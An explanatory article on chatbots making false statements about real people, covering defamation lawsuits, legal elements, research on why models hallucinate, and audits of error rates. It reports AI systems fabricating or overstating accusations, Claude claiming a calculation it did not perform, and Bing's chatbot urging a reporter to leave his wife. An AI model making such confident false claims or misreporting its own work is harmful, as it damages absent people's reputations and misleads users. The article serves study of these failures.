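# False statements by chatbots about real people: harm to reputation, the law, and trust between people

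## What counts as a false statement about a third party

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write new text. People ask these chatbots about other people, such as a job applicant, a builder or a politician. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Many hallucinations, such as a wrong year of birth, are harmless, but others accuse a real person of a crime. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a user who asks which crimes a certain professor has committed and gets an invented list.

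Since 2023, people and companies have sued over such accusations, mostly under defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. The plaintiffs are usually third parties, meaning people or organisations that an AI system makes statements about or acts upon, and that are not its users. A user has accepted the terms of use and may have seen a warning that the system makes mistakes, whereas a third party has agreed to nothing and often does not know that the exchange took place. Somebody who types their own name into a chatbot is the user of that conversation, but becomes a third party when someone else asks the same question.

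### Four kinds of error

Tilda Marrowby does not exist, and neither does the newspaper that printed this item about her:

> Prosecutors have charged Tilda Marrowby, a bookkeeper and the treasurer of Eastmere Rowing Club, with stealing £6,000 from the club. Marrowby denies it. "I have kept every receipt," she told the *Eastmere Courier*. She is not related to Matilda Marrowby, the Eastmere solicitor who went to prison for fraud in 2019.

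Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Tilda Marrowby is, and the chatbot has this item to draw on. If it says that a previous employer dismissed her for drinking, that is a **fabrication**, a false claim that no source supports. A chatbot can also invent evidence for a fabrication. In *Large Libel Models*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh describes programs that produce false allegations "complete with invented quotes and invented newspaper articles".

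If the chatbot answers that Marrowby went to prison for fraud in 2019, the error is a **conflation**, a false claim made by merging facts about two people or firms, often with similar names. The prison sentence is real, but it was Matilda's. The law firm BCLP calls this "libel by juxtaposition". Another law firm, Haynes Boone, describes a lawsuit alleging that Microsoft's Bing search engine confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist called Jeffrey Battle.

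"Marrowby stole £6,000 from her rowing club" is an **overstatement**, a claim that goes beyond what a real source says. The newspaper reported that she had been charged, but the chatbot said she was guilty. Newspapers often face claims over this kind of error, and two American lawsuits now raise them over AI output. The US markets regulator, the SEC, accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on registration only, and the case ended in a settlement without any admission. Grybniak alleges that AI output from Google and X nonetheless cited a federal court ruling as having established fraud. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that one of the disputed answers seems half right, because the SEC did accuse him of fraud but apparently no court upheld the accusation.

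Finally, the chatbot might quote Marrowby as telling the *Courier* that she "only borrowed the money". That is a **false attribution**, which credits someone with words, works or acts that are not theirs. In an account on the website of the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), a writer describes finding invented quotations attributed to them in a published story. The publisher refused to remove one until the writer invoked British data-protection law.

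The four kinds overlap. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative who is suing Google, alleges that its search summaries wrongly described him as serving a life sentence and named Wikipedia as the source. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). If he is right, the summaries made a false claim about him and falsely attributed it to Wikipedia. BCLP also lists "libel by omission", where the output is true but a missing fact changes its meaning. If a jury acquits Marrowby, "Marrowby faced a theft charge" is still true but misleads by leaving out the acquittal. This is closest to overstatement, because readers will infer more than the record supports.

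Sometimes the output alone does not show which kind of error a chatbot made. ChatGPT described Brian Hood, who had exposed a bribery scandal, as one of the people convicted in it. AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, classifies this as an omission, but it could as easily be a fabrication or a conflation of Hood with someone else in the scandal.

How easily a careful reader can catch an error depends on the kind of error. A reader who checks an overstatement against the newspaper finds the word "charged" and can correct the mistake. A reader who checks a fabrication finds no source, which ought to raise suspicion, though some readers will assume that the source is merely hard to find. Conflation is probably the worst case for the person concerned, because the reader finds a genuine court record with a nearly identical name, which seems to confirm the claim.

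### Three routes to a reader

A private chat has one reader, the person who asked. The text sits in that user's account and on the company's servers, and Marrowby will hear of it only if the user tells her. She can ask the chatbot the same question, but answers vary from one request to the next, so an answer without the false statement does not prove that other people got one too. It is also hard for an outsider to establish how many people read the statement. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, he alleged that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google called the figure unreliable. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), let it stand for the time being because a plaintiff's allegations need only be possible at that stage.

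AI search summaries are machine-written answers that appear above search results, such as Google's AI Overviews. Anyone who searches for Marrowby's name may see one, even without choosing to consult a chatbot. For a private person, the people searching are a small group with a strong interest in the answer, such as employers, landlords and prospective clients. Marrowby can also search for herself, so she has a better chance of finding a false statement than she would if it appeared in a private chat, but she may still miss it because the summary depends on the exact words of the search. UTS (2026), an Australian university, describes a German case about two Munich publishers in which the false summary appeared when people added the word "scam" to a company's name, as Google's autocomplete feature suggested. Summaries also change over time. Keene's complaint lists differing statements on dates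 from May 2025 to September 2026, along with the names of people who saw the same or similar results. It describes the statements as "accessible to tens of millions of users daily", but that figure can only describe the reach of the search engine, since far fewer people will have looked up James Keene.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as posting online or sending email. If an agent publishes a blog post about Marrowby, the claim can spread without anyone asking about her. The post stays at one address and reads the same for every visitor. Search engines can list it and other language models can draw on it, so there is no obvious limit to how many people may read it. But Marrowby can also find the post and save a copy, which gives her better evidence than a chat she never saw. If an agent instead emails the rowing club's chair, the claim reaches one reader, and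 Marrowby may be as unaware of it as she would be of a private chat. In either case, the text may go out without any human reading it first.

### From output to harm

A false statement damages a person's reputation only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it. The law firm Benesch advises people who want to sue to collect evidence of all three, because courts care whether they happened.

People who read a chatbot's false statement may not believe it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first American case to produce a reasoned ruling, the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim about the radio host Mark Walters doubted it at first and established within 90 minutes that it was wrong. Other plaintiffs say that people believed the false statements and acted on them. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that customers left after they saw a false statement in Google's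 results that the state's attorney general was suing the firm. In a complaint quoted in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, a Utah man named Murray says that he lost clients, that contracts were cancelled, and that people trusted the information from Google over his own explanation. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and to prove them they would have to show that the customers left because of the output.

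A false statement can also do harm when people only partly believe it. A client choosing between two bookkeepers does not need to be convinced that Marrowby is a thief; a doubt is enough reason to pick the other one. Wolf River's founder, in remarks that The Daily Upside reprints, called the false claim a "red flag". Volokh argues in a post in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of articles on these cases, that a statement can be legally defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error.

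People can act on a claim by repeating it. Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player, receives facts about another player of the same name and prints them. The newspaper's readers then see the claim under a reporter's name and without the chatbot's warning. The newspaper also takes on a legal risk, because reprinting someone else's libel can lead to a lawsuit, as the Student Press Law Center's *Four elements of libel law* (2001) explains.

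A large audience therefore does not always mean a large harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 strangers read an agent's post about Marrowby and 200 believe it, but only two of those 200 would ever have hired a bookkeeper in Eastmere. She loses two clients. Now suppose that 20 prospective clients read a search summary about her, 10 believe it, and five of those 10 go elsewhere.

### The elements of defamation

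In the United States defamation is a matter of state law, and the details vary from state to state, as the Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* points out. The core is much the same everywhere. EFF's *Defamation*, a guide from a digital-rights group, takes its list of elements from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of American case law. In plain words, and with each element set against the chain from output to harm, they come to this:

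| Element | What Marrowby would have to prove | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | The output contained an untrue and damaging claim that a reader could take as fact | The output, and whether someone believes it |
| Publication | At least one person other than Marrowby received it | Someone reads it |
| Identification | Readers would understand that the claim was about her | Someone reads it and connects it with her |
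| Fault | The company was careless or worse | Before the chain starts, or after a complaint, while the output continues |
| Injury | Her reputation or income suffered | Someone acts on it |

"Publication" has a much wider meaning in defamation law than in ordinary speech. Under the Restatement's definition, communication to one person "other than the person defamed" is enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* cites this definition in reply to the argument that a chatbot's answer to a single user is not published, and adds that defamation law has always covered personal letters and telephone calls. A private chat can therefore count as publication in principle, but Marrowby's screenshot of her own conversation with the chatbot shows only that she received the claim herself. She needs to show that someone else received it, and the company probably has the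 records that would identify any other recipient.

The table has no row for whether readers believe the statement, and courts differ on how to treat that question. The Georgia court in *Walters* asked whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, and whether the journalist did. Delaware law, according to Adams, does not require proof that anyone believed the statement. Google has argued in Keene's case that its AI Overviews are not statements of fact, in part because of a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". If courts generally accepted that argument, a disclaimer could defeat many claims before a court considered the damage.

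For some grave accusations, which lawyers call defamatory per se, American courts can presume harm without requiring the plaintiff to prove a specific financial loss. The Georgia court held that Walters had rebutted this presumption by admitting to having suffered no harm.

Fault is hard to apply to a chatbot because it concerns the speaker's state of mind, and the law does not recognise a language model as having one. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an article by two lawyers, suggests that courts may look instead at how the company designed and trained the model, and at whether it corrected false output after a complaint. A private person like Marrowby would generally have to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement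 was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Volokh argues, tentatively, that a company might meet even the actual-malice standard if it receives notice that its system is making a particular false statement and refuses to act.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The first complaints date from 2023, when Hood objected to ChatGPT's account of the bribery case, Walters sued OpenAI in June and Battle sued Microsoft in July. A court sent Battle's case to private arbitration. Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. In April, Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim about the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot, and they settled within four months. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Walters on May 19, 2025. Keene's case against Google reached federal court in September 2025, and Starbuck sued Google separately in October. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for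 what its AI says* reports that on May 28, 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements about the two publishers in its AI Overviews. By June, Volokh had counted nine such lawsuits in American courts. On July 24 Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google, and in September a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's go ahead. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026, whose allegations cover search summaries from as recently as late September.

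## Why models invent claims about people, and whether this is deception

Companies build the language model behind a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, refuses some requests and, ideally, admits when it does not know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages push models towards inventing facts. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

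"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with questions about its first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three got the title and year wrong, and two also named the wrong university, giving Harvard and MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon.

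### Errors from pretraining

Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should be expected to make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. The proof compares writing with checking. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random, and the only task is to sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count its answer as "valid" when that probability exceeds a cutoff, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. Then:

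error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down. The term in brackets is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right.

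The formula follows from the two mistakes a model can make on the quiz. It can accept a false statement, which means that it gives the statement a probability above the cutoff and will sometimes write it. It can also reject a true one. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. The true ones among them can hold very little of that probability, because there are few of them and each falls below the cutoff, so the rest must go to false statements. Both mistakes therefore add to the model's chance of writing something false. The formula has a factor of 2 because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz.

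No pattern in language links a person's name to their birthday, for example. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 guesses.

We can estimate how often that will happen from the share of birthday statements that appear only once in the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 repeat the birthdays of famous people, and the other 200 each concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the share that appear only once is 20%. By a statistical method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing, this share also estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up belongs to someone the text has missed. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, there are probably many species still to see. About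 20% of birthday questions will therefore concern people the model has no date for. If it names a date as readily for them as for everyone else, it will be wrong about 20% × 364/365 of the time, or 19.9%.

The model could in principle remember all 200 rare birthdays. They matter because they show how many other birthdays are missing.

The exact theorem also subtracts corrections for chance, which depend on the amount of text. With 1,000 statements, the corrections are so large that the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. With 100 million statements and the same 20% share, they come to about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time.

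Most facts about private people are like their birthdays, in that no pattern predicts them and few documents record them. Examples are where Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper, went to school and whether she has ever been in court. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, and rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages give it. The theory therefore predicts that models will mostly invent claims about people who have had little written about them.

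However, its definition of truth is narrower than a court's. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same subject, notes that the 2024 framework behind this work counts anything in the source documents as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. If the *Eastmere Courier* had libelled Marrowby, a model that repeated the libel would not be hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the training text has no errors, and add that the errors in real text probably lead models to make more errors.

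### Tests that reward guessing

A finished chatbot could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. They think chatbots keep guessing because of how developers grade them.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, even when the question is someone's birthday and the chance of being right is 1 in 365. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

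"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model, in the question, how sure it should be before it answers. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. For any threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), so a 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1 and a 90% threshold a penalty of 9. A blind guess at a birthday, which loses no points under ordinary grading, would lose almost 3 on average at the 75% threshold.

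The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below show those results with the penalties applied.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
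| Score if an error costs 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. With either penalty, it scores much lower than the other model, and both score below a model that never answers. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have answered less often with that instruction.

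Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how a method for reducing errors fares under ordinary grading. They put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the method.

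That is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but weaker evidence about why any particular chatbot guesses, because a company can penalise errors in its own training even if public benchmarks do not. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewarding "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers in experiments that included mathematics problems.

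The proposed scoring poses a further problem for third parties because it penalizes every wrong answer to a question equally. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical. A model that followed the 75% rule perfectly would answer whenever it was 80% sure, and one in five of those answers would be false. That error rate may be acceptable in a quiz, but it is too high for telling an employer that Marrowby has been to prison.

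### The half-familiar name

Other researchers have looked inside models to see what happens when they answer or decline. They search for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers found that Claude refused by default and answered only when something suppressed that default. They had expected to find something that made Claude refuse when it lacked an answer.

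When researchers asked Claude about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people became active and switched off its default refusal to answer. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to the model, the refusal stayed on and Claude declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features and asked about Batkin again. Claude replied that Batkin played chess.

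In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 family of small models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones.

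On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model refuse nearly every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the pretrained version of Gemma, before any training as a chatbot, so post-training apparently adapted an existing signal of familiarity to control refusals.

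A model may invent an answer when it recognises a person's name but doesn't know what was asked about them. Anthropic reports that the "known" features sometimes become active when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This switches off the refusal, and Claude produces something plausible. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper in the right field that he did not write. It said it could not name a paper when they asked the same question about a less well-known researcher.

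So the people most at risk may be those with a little fame. A model has plenty of correct material about Michael Jordan, and the default refusal should protect a complete stranger. But the name of a local councillor, or of a witness in an old trial, may occur often enough in the training text to seem familiar, even though the text contains almost nothing else about them. People like Marrowby, whose surname also belongs to a convicted fraudster, may not be in this group, because models may recognize names too exactly to confuse the two. In one example from Ferrando and colleagues, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the "unknown" feature.

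This account is plausible, but the evidence for its most important part is thin. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the half-familiar names, those that fell between known and unknown. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short questions. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, found that some models, such as Google's older Gemma-7B-IT, often made up answers even about invented people. They suspect that for certain kinds of question a model can apply the same simple calculation to any name and get something that looks like an answer, but they call their evidence suggestive, not direct.

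Once a model has started to answer, its inventions follow a pattern. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists in which a wrong candidate competed with the right one. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. For Claude at a low reasoning setting, the error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The paper concludes that models are misled by specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and an institution or a prize, which can outweigh the condition that determines the right answer.

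The same thing could explain ChatGPT's error about Brian Hood, the whistleblower in the bribery case. Hood was connected to the scandal, and the model may have retained that association but not his role in it. This is a guess, because nobody has traced how the model produced that answer.

True and invented details can also appear in the same sentence. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, checked 157 biographies by an early version of ChatGPT and found that the share of false material rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six. One sentence gave a man's correct date of birth and then the wrong town. Sentences in biographies often begin with something safe, such as "He was born", and end with the detail the model has to supply. A reader who recognises the first half as true has some reason to trust the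 second.

### What search changes

A chatbot with access to the web can look up the *Courier*'s item about Marrowby instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They add that search does not eliminate them, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing clear.

Search can also introduce new errors, because the model has to work out whom each page is about. A search for "Marrowby Eastmere fraud" would probably return both the report of Tilda's charge and older reports of Matilda's prison sentence. The *Courier* says that the two women are not related, but a court reporter in 2019 would have had no reason to mention Tilda. If the model conflates the two women, its false claim will come with a link to a genuine article.

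A model can overstate a claim when it shortens what it has read. For example, it might shorten "Prosecutors have charged Marrowby with stealing £6,000" to "Marrowby stole £6,000". Words like "charged" and "alleged" are easy to lose in a two-line summary because the sentence still reads well without them.

Jeffery Battle alleges conflation and Sergii Grybniak alleges overstatement, and both complaints fit this pattern. The lawsuits are too few to show whether search adds more errors about people than it removes, but it seems likely to produce fewer pure fabrications and more false claims based on a real source.

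### Lying, bullshit, careless speech and gossip

If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person may well say it lied. On the usual definition, lying is asserting something you believe to be false and intending the listener to believe it. In *AI Gossip* (2025), Krueger and Osler, two philosophers at the University of Exeter, summarise the common view that chatbots cannot lie because they are text predictors without experiences or intentions.

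If a model contains a signal that separates known names from unknown ones, as studies of features suggest, it might sometimes make a claim despite that signal, which would at least resemble lying. Anthropic describes Claude claiming to have done a calculation when the researchers could find no trace of one. But in the misfires described in the same research, the "known" features are active, so the model's internal state matches its confident answer. This is the strongest objection to describing false claims about people as lies, because it makes such claims closer to honest mistakes.

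Marrowby would lose her clients over a chatbot's false accusation whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The program has no such intention, and in most cases neither does the company or the user. If people were responsible only for lies, almost nobody would be responsible for the accusation.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the word "bullshit" to "hallucination", using it in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who cares enough about the truth to hide it. According to Krueger and Osler, the label is partly meant to put responsibility on the designers. "Hallucination" suggests that a machine has misperceived something, a glitch that is nobody's fault, whereas a company that builds a bullshit generator has made a choice. OpenAI also rejects the idea that hallucinations are a mysterious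 glitch, because it says their statistical causes are understood.

The strongest objection to this account is that it goes too far. Krueger and Osler write that chatbots "blindly predict text" and bullshit even when what they say is true. But a model that declines to discuss Michael Batkin because the name is unfamiliar is not predicting text completely blindly, and Ferrando and colleagues found other features that helped to predict when an answer would be wrong. If every output counts as bullshit, the term also cannot distinguish a careful system from a reckless one.

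The charge of bullshit, or indifference to truth, fits the people who set the tests better than it fits the models. Students bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing, and developers create the same incentive when they give models no credit for "I don't know". The indifference is then in the grading, which people chose and can change. This version is also closer to the actual-malice test in American defamation law, where lying corresponds to knowing falsehood and bullshit roughly to reckless disregard for the truth. A court would still have to find that the company, not the program, was reckless.

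In 2024, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell used the term "careless speech" for output that sounds plausible and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They put less weight on the speaker's state of mind and argue that the law should require the companies that provide language models to reduce such output. The provider would be responsible from the start, and nobody would have to prove an intention to deceive.

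The weak point of such a duty is the standard that companies would have to meet. A company might do everything regulators could reasonably ask, and its chatbot might still make a false accusation in one answer out of a million. The company has arguably not been careless, but that answer may be about Marrowby. The duty was also proposed mainly out of concern about slow damage to science, education and shared knowledge, which is a reason for regulation but does not by itself give one injured person a claim.

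Krueger and Osler accept that chatbots bullshit and argue that some of them also gossip. They define gossip as talk between a speaker and a listener about an absent person. It has to go beyond common knowledge, and the speaker usually accuses the absent person of breaking some norm. It also tends to make the speaker and listener feel closer. Most of this fits a chatbot that tells a user something discreditable about Marrowby. Bad health advice from a chatbot harms the user who believes and follows it, whereas gossip harms someone outside the conversation, who may lose a job or a flat without learning why.

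Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots can gossip even though a program has none of the motives people have, such as malice or a wish to bond, because companies supply something similar by design. They give chatbots a friendly tone, a memory of earlier conversations and a natural voice, all of which encourage users to trust them. On this view, a company that designs its chatbot to feel like a friend bears some responsibility when users believe what it tells them about other people. Users may share the blame if they plant a rumour for a chatbot to spread.

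Critics may also say that "slander" already covers these cases. The paper answers that the boundaries between such terms are blurred among humans too, and that a separate word is useful if it helps people notice the harm. That is fair, but the word also makes the program sound like the culprit, and the paper sometimes describes chatbots' "annoyance" with a person. This draws attention away from the companies that the paper argues should be held responsible.

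### The Kevin Roose case

Their main evidence concerns Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. In February 2023 he published an account of a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The article spread widely, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

Afterwards, friends and readers began sending Roose screenshots in which other chatbots were hostile to him, including some that had no connection with Bing. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs of complaints and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

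AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought it likely that online discussions of Sydney had entered the training data of later models, which then associated Roose with the chatbot's downfall. Krueger and Osler know of no human who had accused Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, so they conclude that the accusations began with the chatbots and spread from one to another. They call such gossip "feral". People lose their listeners' trust if their stories get too wild, but nothing similar limits gossip that spreads when one system's output becomes another's training data.

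The screenshots do not establish that this happened. The researchers' explanation starts with human discussion, and since the companies train on much of the same web, several models could have picked up the same association independently. The question "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?" asks for an opinion, and sensationalism is such a common complaint about reporters that a model could produce it without any source about Roose. The screenshots are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to send a reporter a chatbot's insults than a bland summary of his career.

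Better evidence would be a distinctive false detail, such as an invented quotation, that appeared first in one system's output, then on a web page, and then in the output of a second system trained later. Krueger and Osler report nothing that specific in this case.

Still, the route they describe is plausible. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated errors from their training text, and it should make little difference whether a human or a machine wrote the error. If an agent posts a false claim about Marrowby and 20 websites copy it, the claim is no longer like the rarely mentioned facts that models tend to get wrong. A model trained on those pages could learn it as reliably as Einstein's birthday.

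## Audits of how often chatbots misstate people, quotations and sources

If the theory is right, models should invent the most about people who have left few written traces. Auditors can check this by asking a chatbot questions and comparing its answers with a reliable record, but most have chosen people and events that are easy to look up. Their published error rates range from about 1% to more than half. Much of that spread arises because some audits count false claims within long answers, while others count questions answered wrongly.

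### Questions about people

PersonQA is an OpenAI test made up of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI (2025) gave results for three models in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document describing how the company tested the new models. The older o1 answered 16% of the questions wrongly, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini.

o3 did not know less than o1. It got 59% of the questions right, against 47%, but it also tried to answer far more of them. Subtracting the right and wrong answers from 100% leaves 37% of questions on which o1 apparently gave no answer, and only 8% for o3. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", true and false alike, and that it did not yet understand why.

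In August 2025 OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download, answered 49% and 53% of PersonQA questions wrongly. It also listed o4-mini at 36% wrong, compared with 48% in an earlier report, although the model's share of right answers was still 36%. A revised version of the model or a change in the test could explain the difference, so PersonQA figures from different documents are risky to compare.

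The August results also came from models without web access, so they measure what a model can reproduce from its training. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so its users would probably have seen fewer errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days after the gpt-oss results, used different tests for hallucination. In one, FActScore, models write biographies of notable people. The researchers had o3 list every factual claim in each biography, look the claims up online in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of its biographical claims wrong and o3 got 24% wrong, according to the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the rates fell to about 1% for gpt-5-thinking and between 5% and 6% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

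Search removed roughly three quarters of the false claims in the biographies that both models wrote. This is fairly good evidence that search does more good than harm for notable people, who have plenty of accurate pages about them. The same may not be true for Tilda Marrowby, who shares her surname with a convicted fraudster.

The grading has weaknesses too. On a related test, OpenAI had humans check a model's verdicts on individual claims, and they agreed with 75% of the verdicts. After reviewing the disagreements, the company concluded that the model tended to catch more errors than the humans did. But a grader that relies on the web will pass a false claim about someone if enough websites repeat it.

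A low error rate per claim can still mean a high rate per biography. If each biography makes 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 3.7% chance of being false, 53% of biographies would contain at least one false claim. At 1% per claim, 18% would. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the biographies of people about whom the model has the least information.

Earlier models did much worse. Yeh and colleagues divided biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT into 18,785 short units of text and found that 15% of the units were false. That figure understates the problem, because they counted harmless words such as "he" and "on" as correct. The rate was 36% for numbers, which in a biography include dates, ages and, for some people, the length of a prison sentence.

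OpenAI has since changed its measure again. The hallucinations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses neither PersonQA nor FActScore. OpenAI instead ran the new model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and counted how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned against reading the results as rates in ordinary use, because it had picked conversations likely to produce errors.

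Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026) that the card does not always properly explain how the company ran its tests. The newer test is closer to real use than PersonQA. But it counts errors about people together with all other errors, and nobody can compare its results with the 2025 figures to see whether false statements about people have become rarer.

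### What the percentage is a percentage of

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, has a general test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Results vary widely between models. The firm gives each model a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread.

The firm calculates the hallucination rate using only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. If a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. A model that answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 48 has a better rate, 12 out of 60, or 20%, even though it made more errors.

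The April 2025 results on PersonQA show how much the choice matters. In the table, any question a model got neither right nor wrong is assumed to be one it declined.

| PersonQA, April 2025 | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| No answer | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

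By the first two measures of error, o4-mini is the worst of the three. By Artificial Analysis's measure, o3 is slightly worse, because it almost never declined to answer questions it could not get right.

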